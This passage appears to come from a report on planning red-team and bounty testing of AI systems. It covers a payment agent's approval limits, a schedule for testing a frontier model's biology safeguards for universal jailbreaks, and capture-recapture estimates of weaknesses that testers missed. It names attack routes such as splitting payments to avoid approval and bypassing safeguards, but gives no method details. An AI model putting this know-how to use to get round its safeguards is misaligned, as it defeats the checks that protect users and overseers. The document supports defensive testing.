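Nine expert tests are a lot, and the company could need fewer if it limited what the agent can do. If a person had to approve payments above a small amount, the daily loss from a weakness might fall from $2,000 to $500. The best interval between expert tests would then double to about 80 days, and the combined cost of tests and losses would fall from $725,000 to about $362,000. This would be better than the original schedule unless the approvals cost more than the saving. The testers would also have to check whether an attacker could avoid approval by splitting one large payment into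 many small ones.

### A frontier model with biology safeguards

The developer of a leading model can't realistically aim to remove every weakness. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system AISI had tested by December 2025 could be bypassed in some way. The schedule below instead aims for a mean exposure of 30 days for universal jailbreaks of the biology safeguards. If each round has a 50% chance of finding one, the developer needs an expert round every 20 days. The budget is $6 million.

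| Work | Regular dates | Triggers | Hours per year | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite | Nightly | Any change to the model, system prompt or filters | 2,000 | 5% |
| Automated adaptive attack | Weekly | New model or attack technique | 3,000, plus 600,000 chip-hours | 35% |
| Expert rounds | Every 20 days | Launch of a new model; severe jailbreak elsewhere that may transfer | 7,200 | 30% |
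| Bounty | Open all year, with a campaign at each launch | Fall in the number of active participants | 3,000 to check reports | 15% |
| Reserve | None | Independent tests of severe repairs | 3,600 | 15% |

Experts cost $250 an hour, staff cost $100 an hour, and computing costs $3 per chip-hour. The amount of computing is slightly less than OpenAI used in its work on GPT-5.6. The developer should run an expert round on each new model before release and keep testing older models for as long as customers can use them.

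The bounty has about $600,000 for prizes. For comparison, OpenAI's top prize for a biology jailbreak is $50,000, and *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports a $300,000 prize fund for attacks on models from several leading companies. Prizes may need to rise during the year. *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* (Hale, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced higher bug bounty rewards in November 2026.

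The least certain number is the 50% chance of success in each round. A round has 400 expert hours, which gives a 50% chance if finding a universal jailbreak takes about 580 hours on average. AISI's experts needed only about seven hours for one system, while the crowd in Anthropic's public demonstration spent about 3,700 hours and found one clear universal jailbreak. If 3,700 hours is the right average for this model and these experts, each round has a 10% chance of success, and the mean exposure is about 185 days, six times the developer's limit, even if the developer completes every test on time.

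Nearly all the expert hours should go to biology. Davies described safeguards that took ten minutes to break. If the safeguards in other areas are that weak, a few hours of testing are enough to prove it. The developer then needs to repair them before it pays for more attacks.

### Evidence and judgement in the schedules

The evidence is best for the order of the work and weakest for the exact numbers.

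| Part of the schedules | Basis |
|---|---|
| Testing after changes as well as on fixed dates | Good evidence from software bugs and from updates to AI models |
| Changing testers and methods between rounds | Good evidence that people and tools find different weaknesses |
| Bounty campaigns after major changes | Evidence from software bounties; little from AI systems |
| Expert hours needed to find a biology jailbreak | A few measurements, which differ by a factor of several hundred |
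| Prices for experts and prizes | Real examples, but too few to give a market rate |
| Number of new weaknesses, daily losses and detection probability | Illustrative; each operator has to replace them |
| Budget shares and the 30-day limit | Judgement |

### Estimating what two teams missed

An operator can get its own figure for the detection probability by checking how many weaknesses two separate teams both find, a method called capture-recapture. If the property company's teams find 12 and 10 weaknesses, with 4 in common, they have found 18 of an estimated 30 between them and have probably missed about 12.

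The estimate is very rough when the teams find so few of the same weaknesses. A standard correction for small samples lowers the total to about 28, with an upper 95% limit of about 41. The number of weaknesses that both teams missed could therefore be anywhere from zero to 23. The operator should report this range with the estimate.

*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists the three counts the method needs: the defects that only the first inspector found, those that only the second found, and those that both found. The operator has to keep each team's original list, because these counts can't be recovered from a combined report with the duplicates removed. The method also assumes that the inspectors work independently.

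The system also has to stay the same while both teams work. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version for software in which one team leaves the vulnerabilities it finds unrepaired until a second team has searched the same code. It warns that the result may have little value if developers are changing the code quickly. The operator of an AI system can give both teams a frozen copy and repair the live system immediately, but the estimate then applies only to the frozen copy.

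The estimate can be much too low when some weaknesses are easier to find than others. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, eight of the ten professionals found the same weakness and six found a second, but the other 47 weaknesses had only about 1.2 finders each on average. Two typical participants would have found about seven weaknesses each, with one or two in common, mostly the easy ones. From these averages, the formula estimates a total of about 29 weaknesses, but the group found 49.

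The estimate can also be too high if the teams look in different places. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, code analysis found 38 weaknesses and automated attacks found 33. The published totals imply that seven of these were found by both methods, which would give an estimated total of 179, compared with the 75 that all the methods found together. Much of the gap probably exists because the methods detect different kinds of weakness. For a useful estimate, both teams should have the same goals, access and time, even if they differ in skill and style.

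A weakness that neither team can find has no effect on the overlap. None of the ten professionals found a flaw in an old server whose page their browsers refused to load, but two versions of the AI agent reached it through a command-line tool. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested scanners that look for exposed passwords and keys in web applications. All nine production scanners missed 27 of the 194 exposed credentials, and only manual analysis found those 27. A large overlap between two similar teams is therefore weaker evidence that few weaknesses remain than the same overlap between a human team and a program.

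Separate estimates for severe and minor weaknesses may help. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found that people rediscovered severe flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers more often than other flaws. A single estimate would mix weaknesses with different chances of discovery. With only a few finds, though, separate estimates may be too uncertain to use.

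The estimate can help an operator decide whether to hire another team immediately. At the property company, a third test costs $40,000 and an open weakness costs $2,000 a day. The test pays for itself if it finds one weakness that would otherwise have stayed open for another 20 days. About 12 weaknesses probably remain undiscovered, so the company should hire the third team, preferably one that works differently from the other two.

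### Revising the schedule after a year

At the end of the year, the operator should replace its guesses with data from its own records. For each weakness, the records should show when it appeared, who found it and when, and which earlier tests missed it. If earlier versions of the system are still available, replaying a successful attack on them can show when the weakness appeared.

Suppose the property company's expert tests found five weaknesses during the year, after earlier expert tests had missed them a total of seven times. The tests found a weakness in 5 of 12 opportunities, so the estimated detection probability is 42%. This is probably too high, because the company cannot count the weaknesses that nobody has found. With five new weaknesses a year instead of three, and a detection probability of 42% instead of 50%, the best interval falls from 40 days to about 28.

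The company does not need to change its schedule immediately. On these new estimates, keeping the 40-day interval would raise the total cost by only about 7%, and five finds are too few to give a reliable rate. It could review the figures after three more tests and shorten the interval if new weaknesses keep appearing as quickly. A large change in daily losses, such as one caused by doubling the agent's payment limit, is a better reason to act at once.

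To revise the budget shares, the operator can divide the cost of each method by the number of weaknesses that only that method found. Suppose the experts cost $360,000 and found four such weaknesses, while automated attacks cost $60,000 and found three. The experts then cost $90,000 per weakness and the automated attacks $20,000. Unless the experts' finds were much more serious, the operator could reasonably try moving the money for one expert test to automated attacks. It would be a mistake to move all the expert money, because automated attacks may have a harder time finding further weaknesses, and the experts may be the only ones who notice new routes of attack.

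The operator should log testers' hours as they work, because overstated hours make a system look harder to break than it is. Anthropic estimated the effort in its first classifier bounty partly from a survey, and notes that participants may have overstated their hours.

If a whole year of tests finds nothing, the operator should plant weaknesses, as in a bounty, and see whether the next team finds them before lengthening the interval. If the team finds most of them, the operator could try an interval one and a half times as long, which would raise the total cost by only about 8% if the old interval was right. If the team finds none, the operator should keep the old interval and change the testers or their methods.
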